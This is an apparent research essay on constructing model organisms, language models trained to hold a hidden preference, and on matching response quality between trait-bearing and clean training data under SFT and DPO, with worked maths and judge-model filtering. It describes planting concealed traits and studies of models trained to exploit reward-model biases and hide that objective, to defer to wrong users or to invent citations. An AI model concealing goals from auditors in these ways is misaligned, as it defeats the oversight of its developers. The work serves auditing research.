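# Matching response quality between trait-bearing and clean examples when training a model to hold a hidden preference

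## What is matched, and why

Language models sometimes pick up leanings that their developers neither intended nor know about. Researchers are building methods to find such leanings, for example by questioning a model at length or by reading its internal activity. A common way to test these methods is to plant a leaning on purpose and see whether they find it. A hidden preference, or trait, is a leaning that researchers train into a model and that the model shows in some contexts without announcing it. The resulting model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, and researchers can use it to study the trait or try out detection methods. Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, argued for building such models in AI safety research, partly because they let researchers test techniques for catching deception "when we know it exists".

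Researchers who plant a preference know the right answer, so they can score audits strictly. The models in *Distill to Detect* (2026) have a planted preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, and an audit succeeds only if it names the right one. A report that the model "seems to like animals" counts as a failure. People can also carry out audits. Anthropic had four teams investigate a model that it had trained to exploit biases in the scoring models used in training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours, that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

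All of this depends on the answer key being right, and it can be wrong in two ways. First, the trait may be too weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two conditions in advance. A model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to draw it out, and its rate had to be more than 20 percentage points above an ordinary model's, even at the low end of the confidence interval. Seven of 13 AuditBench models passed. Second, training may have accidentally taught the model something else along with the trait, and matching response quality guards against one form of this.

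Some evidence suggests that accidents are common. In *Your model organisms might be fried*, Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested existing model organisms and found that they followed instructions less well and had less coherent preferences than the models they came from, though they often still scored well on a standard knowledge test. One commenter thought "fried" was too strong and read the results mostly as evidence of traits that are too conspicuous for a good auditing test. The tests do not show that badly written training responses caused the damage, which might come from narrow training of any sort.

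### One preference, three responses

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models that lean towards Italian dishes when a user asks about food and are otherwise ordinary. Food questions are the trigger context, the kind of prompt on which the trait should appear. The expression rate is the share of responses to such prompts that show the trait. A response counts only if its main recommendation is an Italian dish or it favours Italian food over the alternatives, so a passing mention of an Italian ingredient is not enough.

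A training example consists of a prompt and a response. Suppose a user has a tin of chickpeas, a bag of spinach and half an hour, and asks what to cook. Here are three invented responses.

| Kind of response | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Make a chickpea and spinach curry. Fry a chopped onion for five minutes, add two cloves of garlic, a teaspoon of cumin and a tin of tomatoes, and simmer for ten minutes. Stir in the chickpeas and spinach and cook until the leaves wilt. Serve it with rice, and start the rice first, because it takes longest. |
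| Trait-bearing, matched | Make pasta e ceci, the Italian chickpea and pasta dish. Fry a chopped onion for five minutes, add two cloves of garlic, a teaspoon of rosemary and a tin of tomatoes, and simmer for ten minutes. Stir in the chickpeas and spinach and cook until the leaves wilt. Serve it over short pasta, and put the pasta water on first, because it takes longest. |
| Trait-bearing, poorly matched | You have to try pasta e ceci! It's a classic Italian dish and so comforting. Just cook some pasta, toss in the chickpeas and spinach, and enjoy! |

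Both Italian responses recommend the same dish, so both are trait-bearing and would pass a check on the trait alone. But the last response has fewer than half as many words as either of the others. It gives no amounts or timings, leaves out the advice about what to start first, and adds two exclamation marks. The quality gap is the difference in answer quality between trait-bearing and clean examples, apart from the trait itself. There is almost no gap between the first two responses, but a large one between the first and the last. Anyone who trained a model on a few thousand examples like the last would be training it on the difference in quality as much as on the food preference.

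### Two ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to reproduce given responses. For each example, training adjusts the model so that the response becomes a little more probable after the prompt, word by word. The procedure doesn't distinguish between "pasta e ceci", which the model is meant to learn, and the missing timings, which are a mistake, so it trains the model to reproduce both.

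Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method. DPO measures both probabilities against a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Whatever the two responses share roughly cancels out, leaving their differences. With the matched Italian response as chosen and the curry as rejected, the difference is mostly Italian food. If the poorly matched response replaces the matched one, the differences also include brevity, vagueness and exclamation marks.

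Planting a preference therefore calls for unusual DPO data. People normally use DPO to improve a model, so they want the chosen response to be better than the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports the conventional wisdom that a larger gap between the two helps, and argues that most of the benefit comes from the quality of the chosen response. Someone planting a preference for Italian food wants the responses to differ in cuisine but be equally good. Even in ordinary DPO data, chosen and rejected responses often differ in features irrelevant to the task, as *DCRM* (2025) notes. One remedy it describes is to have a stronger model revise the rejected response into a chosen one, so that the two differ as little as possible. This would need care for a hidden preference, because the stronger model may well improve the answer while changing the cuisine.

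### Three ways to arrange the data

What "equal quality" means depends on which responses sit next to which prompts.

In a separate-prompts arrangement, the trait-bearing examples answer food questions and the clean examples answer everything else. AuditBench's chat-trained models follow this plan, with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 general ones that start from other prompts. Quality can then be matched only on average, for instance by checking that a judge model (a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two) gives both sets the same mean score. This is a weak check because a recipe and an explanation of mortgage interest answer different questions. If recipes are easier to write well, the food responses could be worse than they should be even when the scores are equal. A direct comparison requires a clean response to the same food prompt.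 That response need not enter the training data, since it is needed only to show what an ordinary answer would have looked like.

In a shared-prompts arrangement, each food prompt has both a clean response and a trait-bearing one. If both go into a single training set, the model will probably show the trait only some of the time. They can instead go into two training sets, one for the model organism and one for a control model that gets the same prompts and the same amount of training without the trait. Because the prompts are shared, quality can be compared prompt by prompt and summarized as a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that one set of responses wins, with a tie counted as half. Equal quality means a win rate of about 50%.

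An overall win rate of 50% doesn't guarantee that the two responses in each pair are equally good. Suppose the Italian responses are clearly better than the clean ones on 50 dinner prompts, because pasta suits a weeknight, and clearly worse on 50 breakfast prompts. The win rate is exactly 50%, but every prompt has a quality gap, and a model could learn that breakfast questions get poor answers. It therefore helps to check the win rate within each kind of prompt as well as overall.

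In preference pairs, the data for DPO, the quality gap depends on where the rejected response comes from. In one of their several constructions, Szablewski and colleagues took pairs from an existing preference dataset and had a language model rewrite the chosen response to add the trait, leaving the rejected response unchanged. The rejected response had already been judged worse than the original chosen one, so the pair keeps whatever quality gap the dataset contained, and the trait is now in the preferred response. In another construction, the original chosen response becomes the rejected one, so the pair differs only by the rewrite and comes much closer to equal quality. The first construction fits their aim of imitating a developer's normal preference training, where chosen responses are usually better and an equal-quality pair might stand out. In that setting, "equal" would more sensibly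 mean that the trait-bearing pairs have the same quality gap as the other pairs.

Converting preference pairs into SFT examples can also undo a match. Szablewski and colleagues built their SFT examples by joining each prompt to its chosen response and dropping the rejected one, and for some models they mixed in general examples from another dataset. The rewritten response may have matched the rejected one closely, but the general examples answer other questions and come from other writers, and nobody has compared the rewritten response with them.

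### Differences that belong to the trait

Some quality differences are intrinsic to the trait, so removing them would remove the trait. One AuditBench behaviour is to defer to users even when they are wrong. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a response that shows this trait has to agree, or at least not object, and agreeing makes the answer worse. The same holds for the AuditBench model that invents citations. A filter that required trait-bearing responses to be as accurate as the clean ones would discard the examples that show the behaviour.

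Incidental differences are introduced when the trait-bearing version is written but aren't required by the trait, such as a lost paragraph or a change in tone. For example, a response rewritten to favor Italian food may also give vaguer timings, which the preference doesn't require. Matching can remove only incidental differences, so they have to be separated from the differences the trait requires before matching begins.

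The sorting is not always as easy as in these cases, because the same trait can inherently lower quality on some prompts and not on others. A preference for Italian food doesn't harm the answer to the chickpea question, but if a user asks for a Thai menu and the assistant steers towards risotto, the trait makes the answer worse. Researchers can leave the Thai menu out of the training data, which narrows the trait, or keep it and accept that part of the quality gap will remain.

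The best description of how the incidental kind arises comes from work on reward models, which score responses during training. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how much such a model's score depends on a single attribute, such as whether a film review is positive. They had a language model rewrite responses to flip only that attribute, but it also changed tone, length and grammar, among other things. To show this, they had the model flip the sentiment and then flip it back. The twice-rewritten responses scored differently from the originals, though the scores should have been similar if only the sentiment had changed. GPT-4o, one of their rewriters, nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was supposed to change.

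The typos matter because fixing them can make the trait-bearing set better than the clean set, which is the less obvious direction for the gap. This happens if a model tidies ordinary responses while rewriting them to include Italian food. Reber and colleagues deal with the problem by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts have been through the rewriter. In the Italian case, this would mean rewriting the clean responses too. The correction assumes that the accidental changes are the same in both directions, and it would fail if, for example, the rewriter dropped a paragraph only when adding an Italian dish.

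A trained model can get worse even when the responses match in content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations and had every assistant response rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. Five models trained on the result gave wrong answers more often on factual and medical questions, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but the increase was still 6.99 points after controlling for length. For comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models with the same settings on a cold version of the same conversations. Those models ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.

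This design uses shared prompts and a proper control, so a general side effect of fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation. Instructing the models to be warm, with no training, produced a similar though smaller and less consistent drop. Warmth itself seems to bring some unreliability, perhaps because warm text and frank correction seldom appeared together in the models' earlier training data. The warm rewrites may also have softened a few claims, in which case part of the effect is incidental. Either way, matched data does not guarantee that a model's answers will be as good as before, so anyone building a model organism has to measure the finished model as well as the examples.

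### What could go wrong

Researchers match quality to avoid two outcomes. The first is that the model learns to associate the trait with worse answers. If the Italian-food assistant were trained on responses like the last one in the table, it might become careless about food in general and give thin replies even to someone who asks how long to boil an egg. An auditor who compared its food answers with its other answers would notice something wrong within minutes. It is unclear whether that counts as finding the preference, so researchers would no longer have a clear correct answer to judge the auditor against.

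The model may also tie the trait to a style. The assistant might recommend pasta only when it writes in the chirpy style of its training examples, and recommend curry when a user asks for a terse reply. The measured expression rate would then depend on how testers phrase their prompts. The style might also trigger the trait, so that a cheerful conversation about holidays drifts towards lasagne. This can happen even when the two sets of examples are equal in quality, because a style can differ without being worse, so equal ratings from a judge model would not reveal the problem. Szablewski and colleagues used several rewriting prompts for their Italian-food data to reduce such stylistic traces.

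In both cases style or quality is a confounder, a feature that varies with the trait in the data so that nobody can separate their effects. When testing detection methods, this probably makes the test too easy. *Three types of model organism*, a short taxonomy, places AuditBench among the "worst-case" organisms, which are supposed to be harder to deal with than the real thing, so that a method that succeeds on them deserves some trust elsewhere. Success doesn't justify that trust if the method is detecting bad writing. Szablewski and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that many existing model organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training data is stylistically unnatural.

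## Why a quality gap is learned along with the trait

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how poorly the model fits the training examples. When the examples are careless Italian recipes, training includes no instruction to copy the Italian part and ignore the carelessness. SFT and DPO use different losses, and a flaw in the responses affects them differently.

### What the SFT loss counts

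Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ the response to it in the training data $D$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that response, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

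The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training data, and the sum runs over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. Every token enters the sum in the same way, whether it expresses the preference or is part of a flaw.

Rearranging the loss shows where this leads. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the distribution that the training responses come from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through the algebra, and the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states the same equivalence:

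$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = H(q) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

$H(q)$ is the unpredictability of the data, which training cannot change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of responses is from the data's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible model by this standard recommends Italian food, omits timings and adds exclamation marks, each as often as the training responses do.

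Leaving out a regular flaw has a price, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound on it. If a fraction $a$ of the training responses have some property and the model produces that property with probability $b$, the divergence is at least

$$a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Suppose 80% of the Italian responses omit timings. A model that omits them 20% of the time has an excess loss of at least 0.83 nats per response, and one that omits them 1% of the time has an excess loss of at least 3.19 nats. This lower bound grows without limit as the model's omission rate $b$ approaches zero. The bound would be the same at the same rates if the property were Italian food instead of missing timings.

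SFT data contains both the preference and the flaw, so the model should learn both on prompts like those in the training set. How it should respond to other prompts is ambiguous. For example, a few thousand careless pasta recipes don't determine how the model should explain boiling an egg, or whether it should write carelessly about holidays. The theory also gives only the direction of the effect. Real training stops well short of the minimum, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* found no studies of how that shortfall changes the results.

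### What the DPO loss counts

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the usual goal of preference training, which is to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model for that goal has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Solving for the reward gives

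$$r(x,y) = \beta\,s(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $s(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under the reference. The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one subtracts the reward of the rejected response $y_l$ from that of the chosen response $y_w$. That leaves a reward difference $\Delta$ and a loss that depends on nothing else:

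$$\Delta = \beta\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big], \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever $\Delta$ grows, whatever makes it grow. To see what could, treat the reward as a sum of three parts:

$$\Delta = w_T\,\Delta T + w_Q\,\Delta Q + w_L\,\Delta L$$

$\Delta T$ is 1 when the chosen response is Italian and the rejected one isn't, $\Delta Q$ is how much better the chosen response is, and $\Delta L$ is how much longer. The model learns the weights $w$. A real model doesn't have just three weights, but this simplification is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose every chosen response is Italian, one point better and one unit longer. Then $\Delta = w_T + w_Q + w_L$, and the loss depends only on the total, so weights of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 1)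 fit equally well. The first set describes a model that prefers Italian food, while the second describes one that writes better answers and has no preference about food. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these sets of weights.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) separate length from the other two parts. They add a length term to $\Delta$ during training, so that the model gets less credit for a long chosen response. This is possible because a program can count tokens, but there is no equivalent count for quality.

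Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* how strong an effect a small difference can have under DPO. They trained a small Llama model on responses with fixed numbers of sections under bold headings, then counted the sections in its answers to new prompts. The model averaged 5.9 sections before training.

| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Sections in the model's answers |
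|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with few sections lowered the model's section count towards theirs. After SFT on responses with nine sections, the model overshot that number, which imitation alone doesn't explain. With DPO, a difference of one section between the paired responses pushed the model far past anything in its data, until nearly every word was a heading. When the paired responses had the same number of sections, the model barely changed, even though that number was only about half its usual. This is probably the best direct argument for matching DPO pairs, though headings are much simpler to learn than good cooking advice.

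A model may also learn from a different feature of a pair than the one researchers labelled. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built DPO pairs from solutions to 3,500 maths problems, using all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. Every version raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that much of the useful signal came from the quality of the reasoning. Similarly, a model trained on pairs labelled "Italian over curry" may learn from some difference other than cuisine.

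### A thousand pairs

Take 1,000 pairs of answers to food questions, with the chosen response always Italian and the rejected one never. A careful reader then picks the better-written response in each pair, ignoring the cuisine. Suppose the Italian response wins 50%, 70% or 95% of the time. (If the Italian responses are usually worse, the signs flip and the arithmetic is the same.)

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how often someone who could see only one unwanted feature would guess the chosen response correctly, counting ties as half. The result should be 50% for every feature the model should not learn. Here quality alone gives 50%, 70% or 95%, while cuisine alone gives 100% in each case.

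Training settles on cuisine only slowly, even though cuisine always predicts the choice and quality sometimes doesn't. The table below comes from a toy version of DPO whose only weights are for trait and quality. Both weights start at zero, and $\Delta Q$ is +1 or −1. The table gives the quality weight as a percentage of the trait weight after gradient descent whose steps add up to 5 (short training) or 500 (long training).

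| Italian response is better in | Pairs where it is worse | At the first step | After short training | After long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 300 | 40% | 26% | 7% |
| 95% | 50 | 90% | 80% | 28% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the pairs in which the Italian answer is worse separate the two weights, and with 50 of them the separation takes a long time. Even then, the quality weight levels off instead of falling to zero, while the trait weight keeps growing. Fine-tuning runs are usually short, so the early columns probably reflect them better, though a two-weight model may be a poor guide to real training.

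At 50%, training doesn't push quality up or down overall, but opposite quality gaps may be cancelling out, as with the dinner and breakfast prompts. Curci and colleagues prove that a model can still make full use of such gaps within each kind of prompt. The 50% figure also doesn't account for features that the reader ignored, such as exclamation marks.

At 70%, quality can't be the whole explanation, but the data doesn't determine how much it explains. A model might learn a strong preference for Italian food and write slightly better everywhere, or it might learn to write better only when it recommends Italian food. Both outcomes fit the data because every pair contains one Italian answer and one clean one.

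At 95%, the 50 contrary pairs may be the reader's mistakes. A reader who misjudges one pair in 20 would report about 50 contrary pairs even in a data set where the Italian answer is always better. The researcher then cannot tell whether the data separates the two explanations slowly or not at all.

Collecting more pairs in the same way doesn't help. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, the score of Curci and colleagues for a feature is

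$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have the feature. If 80% of the Italian answers give timings and 60% of the others do, the score is 60%, whether there are a thousand pairs or a million. More data may even make matters worse. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that standard reward models soon stopped improving with more preference data, and attributes this to growing reliance on irrelevant features.

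### Shortcut learning

Machine learning researchers met this problem long before anyone planted preferences in language models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both features predicted the label in every training image, so nothing in the images indicated which one the researchers wanted the network to use.

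"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differs systematically. This makes shortcuts hard to notice. Suppose a researcher trains a model to hold a hidden preference for Italian food, holds back some of the food prompts, and measures how often the model expresses the preference on them. Those prompts resemble the training prompts, so a model that had learned a shortcut would still do well on them.

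Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much such a test can miss. They trained reward models on pairs of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two scores. When the correlation was zero, the reward models picked the right response in 69.3% of new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, and in 64.5% of pairs where the two scores tended to conflict. When the correlation was 0.9, accuracy was 1.7 points lower on the first kind of pair (67.6%) and 6.7 points lower on the second (57.8%). The large public data set they started from already has a correlation of 0.63.

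Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish between discriminative learning, which uses any feature good enough to tell two classes apart, and generative learning, which has to capture what examples look like. DPO resembles the first and SFT the second. By that reasoning, a DPO model might learn quality instead of the trait, resulting in a low expression rate, while an SFT model should learn both.

The analogy with stars and moons is limited because a picture has a correct label, whereas nobody has written down exactly when an assistant should recommend pasta. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in assistant training in general, the examples show that a behaviour should occur but rarely where it should stop.

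### Matching as statisticians use it

Suppose the patients who take a new drug are older than those who don't. Comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the drug with that of age. Matching means comparing each patient who took the drug with one of the same age who didn't. Exact matches become rare when patients must match on twenty characteristics instead of one, and statisticians have developed methods to deal with this.

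In *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies for Causal Effects* (1983), Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin reduced the characteristics to one number, the propensity score, which is the probability that someone with given characteristics receives the treatment. Among people with the same score, those characteristics have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups, so matching on the score balances all of them at once.

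Stefano Iacus, Gary King and Giuseppe Porro describe a cruder method, coarsened exact matching, in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking* (2012). The researcher divides each characteristic into broad bins, such as ten-year age bands, and groups people who fall into the same bins on every characteristic. The researcher then drops groups that lack either treated or untreated people and reweights the rest.

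For training data, the "treatment" is carrying the trait, and the characteristics to match on include length, the presence of timings and a judge's score. Suppose 300 of 1,000 Italian responses are under 40 words and give no timings, and no clean response fits that description. Coarsened exact matching would discard all 300. A propensity score would come from a classifier trained to distinguish Italian responses from clean ones with the food words masked. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two sets are balanced on whatever it can detect.

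Both methods balance only what someone has measured. Rosenbaum and Rubin's method yields the true effect of a treatment only if no unmeasured characteristic influences both the treatment and the outcome. The 700 surviving Italian responses could still have twice as many exclamation marks, because nobody made a bin for them. Curci and colleagues found this kind of difference in maths answers by two models from the same family. The answers hardly differed in length, but a simple classifier given 11 formatting features, such as bold text, scored 83% at telling them apart, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. It scored 100% for another pair of models. Measurement can also be biased. A judge model that favours long answers can report a match where there is a gap.

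Statisticians also warn against matching on anything the treatment changes. If a drug lowers blood pressure, comparing only patients with equal blood pressure afterwards hides part of the benefit. Matching on accuracy is the same mistake when the trait is deferring to mistaken users, because deferring to them makes responses less accurate.

In a medical study, every patient has an outcome, so matching can be used to estimate an average effect. Training examples have no individual outcomes, because the whole set produces one model. Matching can still balance the trait-bearing and clean examples, which keeps the model from learning a measured difference between them. Unlike a medical statistician, the researcher can also rewrite a poor example instead of discarding it.

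### Reasons a gap might not matter

A language model has already been trained on an enormous number of recipes, including thorough Italian ones and careless Indian ones, so it presumably represents cuisine and care separately and doesn't need to learn them together. The argument so far leaves this out and treats the model as if it started with neither concept, as the star-and-moon network did.

Geirhos and colleagues note that shortcuts persisted in BERT and GPT-2, but these are early pretrained models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent tests in which irrelevant patterns in the training data often but not always did harm, so the objection has some merit. But omitting the timings still lowers the SFT loss, however well the model can tell timings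 from pasta. A separate representation should instead affect how closely the two are linked after training.

Asking the finished model for exact amounts and timings would test this. If the objection is right, the model will supply them and still recommend pasta. If the model has learned to prefer pasta and leave out details as a bundle, it will go back to recommending curry when asked for details, and the expression rate will fall. Larger models, which have presumably learned cleaner distinctions, should also be less affected by the same gap. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar idea, since the training prompt names the flaw so that the model is less inclined to show it without being asked.

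Adding careful clean answers on the same prompts separates the topic from the trait and from low quality, but leaves the trait and low quality linked. Suppose careless Italian answers cover all the food prompts and careful clean answers cover everything else, so food, Italian and careless always occur together. Adding careful curry recipes on food prompts shows that food questions can get careful answers, but not that *Italian* answers can be careful. It also lowers the expression rate. Either careful Italian answers or careless clean ones would separate Italian from careless. For DPO, so would pairs of two Italian answers with the better one chosen.

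If this reply is right, adding, say, 200 careful Italian answers will improve the finished model's food answers more than adding 200 careful curry recipes. If the curry recipes help just as much, the model wasn't tying carelessness to the trait. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar pattern in reward models. In a second experiment, the type of prompt perfectly predicted whether the labeller cared about helpfulness or harmlessness, and accuracy on the opposite combinations was below 55%. Accuracy rose as they added more of those combinations to the training data.

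A model might learn even a small quality gap. In the toy model above, if the Italian response is better in 52% of pairs, the push on quality is only 4% as strong as the push on the trait, and a short training run might be too short for that push to have an effect. But in one of the dialogue data sets that Park and colleagues used, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. DPO models trained on their data nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long on average. Length may be a special case, since it is easy to learn and the ordinary DPO loss doesn't correct for it. A vague difference in helpfulness might have less effect.

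Training several models on data with the same trait but different quality gaps would test this. If small gaps are harmless, answer quality will stay flat until the gap passes some threshold. If SFT is mostly imitation, answer quality will fall roughly in proportion to the gap, but not below the quality of the training responses. Under DPO, it could fall far below that level, as the headings did.

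A variant that pairs equally poor Italian and clean answers would help settle a disagreement about DPO. Geng and colleagues concluded from their larger experiments that the quality gap matters most once the chosen responses are not much worse than the model's own. If so, equally poor pairs should do little damage, provided they are not too poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* instead concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most, which implies that such pairs would do harm even though they are perfectly matched.

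## Scoring and filtering examples with a judge model

The simplest way to close a quality gap is to remove the bad examples. A person could sort a hundred examples by hand, but researchers usually give sets of several thousand to a judge model. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 for two judge models to score 2,000 responses, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. The saving is only worthwhile if the judge applies the same standard to trait-bearing and clean examples, which it may not do.

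### The procedure

The researcher first writes a rubric, a list of qualities for the judge to score. For cooking questions, helpfulness might mean that the answer suits the user's ingredients and time. Correctness might mean that the recipe would work, and clarity might mean that it gives amounts, timings and steps in a sensible order. The rubric leaves out cuisine, and the researcher instructs the judge to ignore it. The judge scores each quality separately because Italian responses could be just as correct as the clean ones but less clear.

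Next, the researcher shuffles the two sets together and removes anything that reveals where a response came from, such as a file name or the instruction to favour Italian food. The judge receives only the user's prompt and the response. This hides the source from the judge but not the trait, because the text still mentions pasta.

The researcher then sets a cut-off and either drops the responses below it or generates new ones for the same prompts. Dropping them can change the mix of topics. If Italian food suits few breakfast questions, the filter will remove most of the Italian breakfast answers and keep the clean ones. Regenerating keeps the prompts but takes more compute.

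Finally, the researcher compares the full score distributions, because equal means can hide a large difference. Suppose half the Italian responses score 5 and half score 9, while every clean response scores 7. Both means are 7, but half the Italian responses are careless. One remedy is coarsened exact matching on the judge's score, which keeps equal numbers of Italian and clean responses within each score band.

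### Filters that look for the trait

Many projects already run a judge over their data or their finished model, but they use it to detect the trait rather than to score response quality. Szablewski and colleagues measured expression rates this way. The judge's verdicts matched the reference labels 88.6% of the time for Italian food and 99.2% of the time for a model trained on false facts about cake baking. They attributed the difference to preferences being more subjective. Neither judge would have detected a quality flaw such as a missing cooking time.

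Other filters remove mentions of the trait from data that should contain none. In one task in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the data consisted of names and the trait was a preference for lions. The judge removed every "Lionel" and "Leo", which had made up 7.9% and 6.0% of the names. It also removed every "Alison", so it may have filtered out too much.

Removing mentions of a preference doesn't always stop a model from learning it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models picked up a preference for an animal from paraphrases written by a model that had it, even after strict checks for faithfulness. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The evidence mostly concerns cases where the paraphrasing model and the trained model are the same,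 but it is a reason not to let a model that already has the trait write the clean examples.

Training a hidden preference also requires examples that show the trait without announcing it. When Sheshadri and colleagues examined the output of auditing tools, they used a classifier to distinguish between a model talking about its planted behaviour and only displaying it. The same distinction would be useful for training data, because a response that opens with "I always recommend Italian food" passes a check for the trait but teaches the model to disclose it.

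None of these filters measures quality, and a high expression rate is weak evidence of it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that were trained on the false baking facts and showed the behaviour equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. They also reviewed 11 earlier projects, all of which reported how often the trained behaviour appeared. Only four partly reported general chat quality, and none reported it fully.

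### How a cut-off can create a gap

Suppose that before filtering, the true quality of both the Italian and the clean responses follows a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores the clean responses correctly but subtracts one point from every Italian response, perhaps because the user never asked for Italian food. The researcher keeps every response that scores at least 7.

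A clean response then needs a true quality of 7 to survive, and an Italian one needs 8. If $c$ is the true quality needed, the survivors' average is

$$7 + \frac{\varphi(c-7)}{1-\Phi(c-7)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve to the left of that point. For clean responses this gives $7 + 0.3989/0.5 = 7.80$, and for Italian ones $7 + 0.2420/0.1587 = 8.53$. The table also includes a judge that makes the opposite mistake and adds a point.

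| Responses | Share that survives | True average of survivors | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| Italian, judge docks a point | 16% | 8.53 | 7.53 |
| Italian, judge adds a point | 84% | 7.29 | 8.29 |

When the judge docks Italian responses one point, filtering two equally good sets leaves the Italian one better by 0.73 points. A model trained on the survivors could learn to write better whenever it recommends Italian food. The judge's scores would not reveal the problem, because the Italian survivors score 0.27 points lower than the clean ones. A researcher who trusted those scores might tighten the filter on the Italian set and widen the true gap. Matching the two sets band by band would also widen it, to a full point if the scores matched perfectly, because an Italian response is one point better in true quality than a clean one with the same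 score.

Regenerating the rejected responses doesn't help. If each attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution, the responses that pass have the same average scores as before. An Italian prompt needs about six attempts on average to produce a passing response, and a clean prompt needs two.

Before filtering, clean responses score 7 on average and Italian responses score 6. The researcher would see the same scores if the judge were fair and the Italian responses really were a point worse. In that case, the cut-off would reduce the true gap from 1 point to 0.27, and matching by score band would remove the rest. The same procedure can therefore reduce a quality gap or create one, and the researcher cannot tell which from the scores alone.

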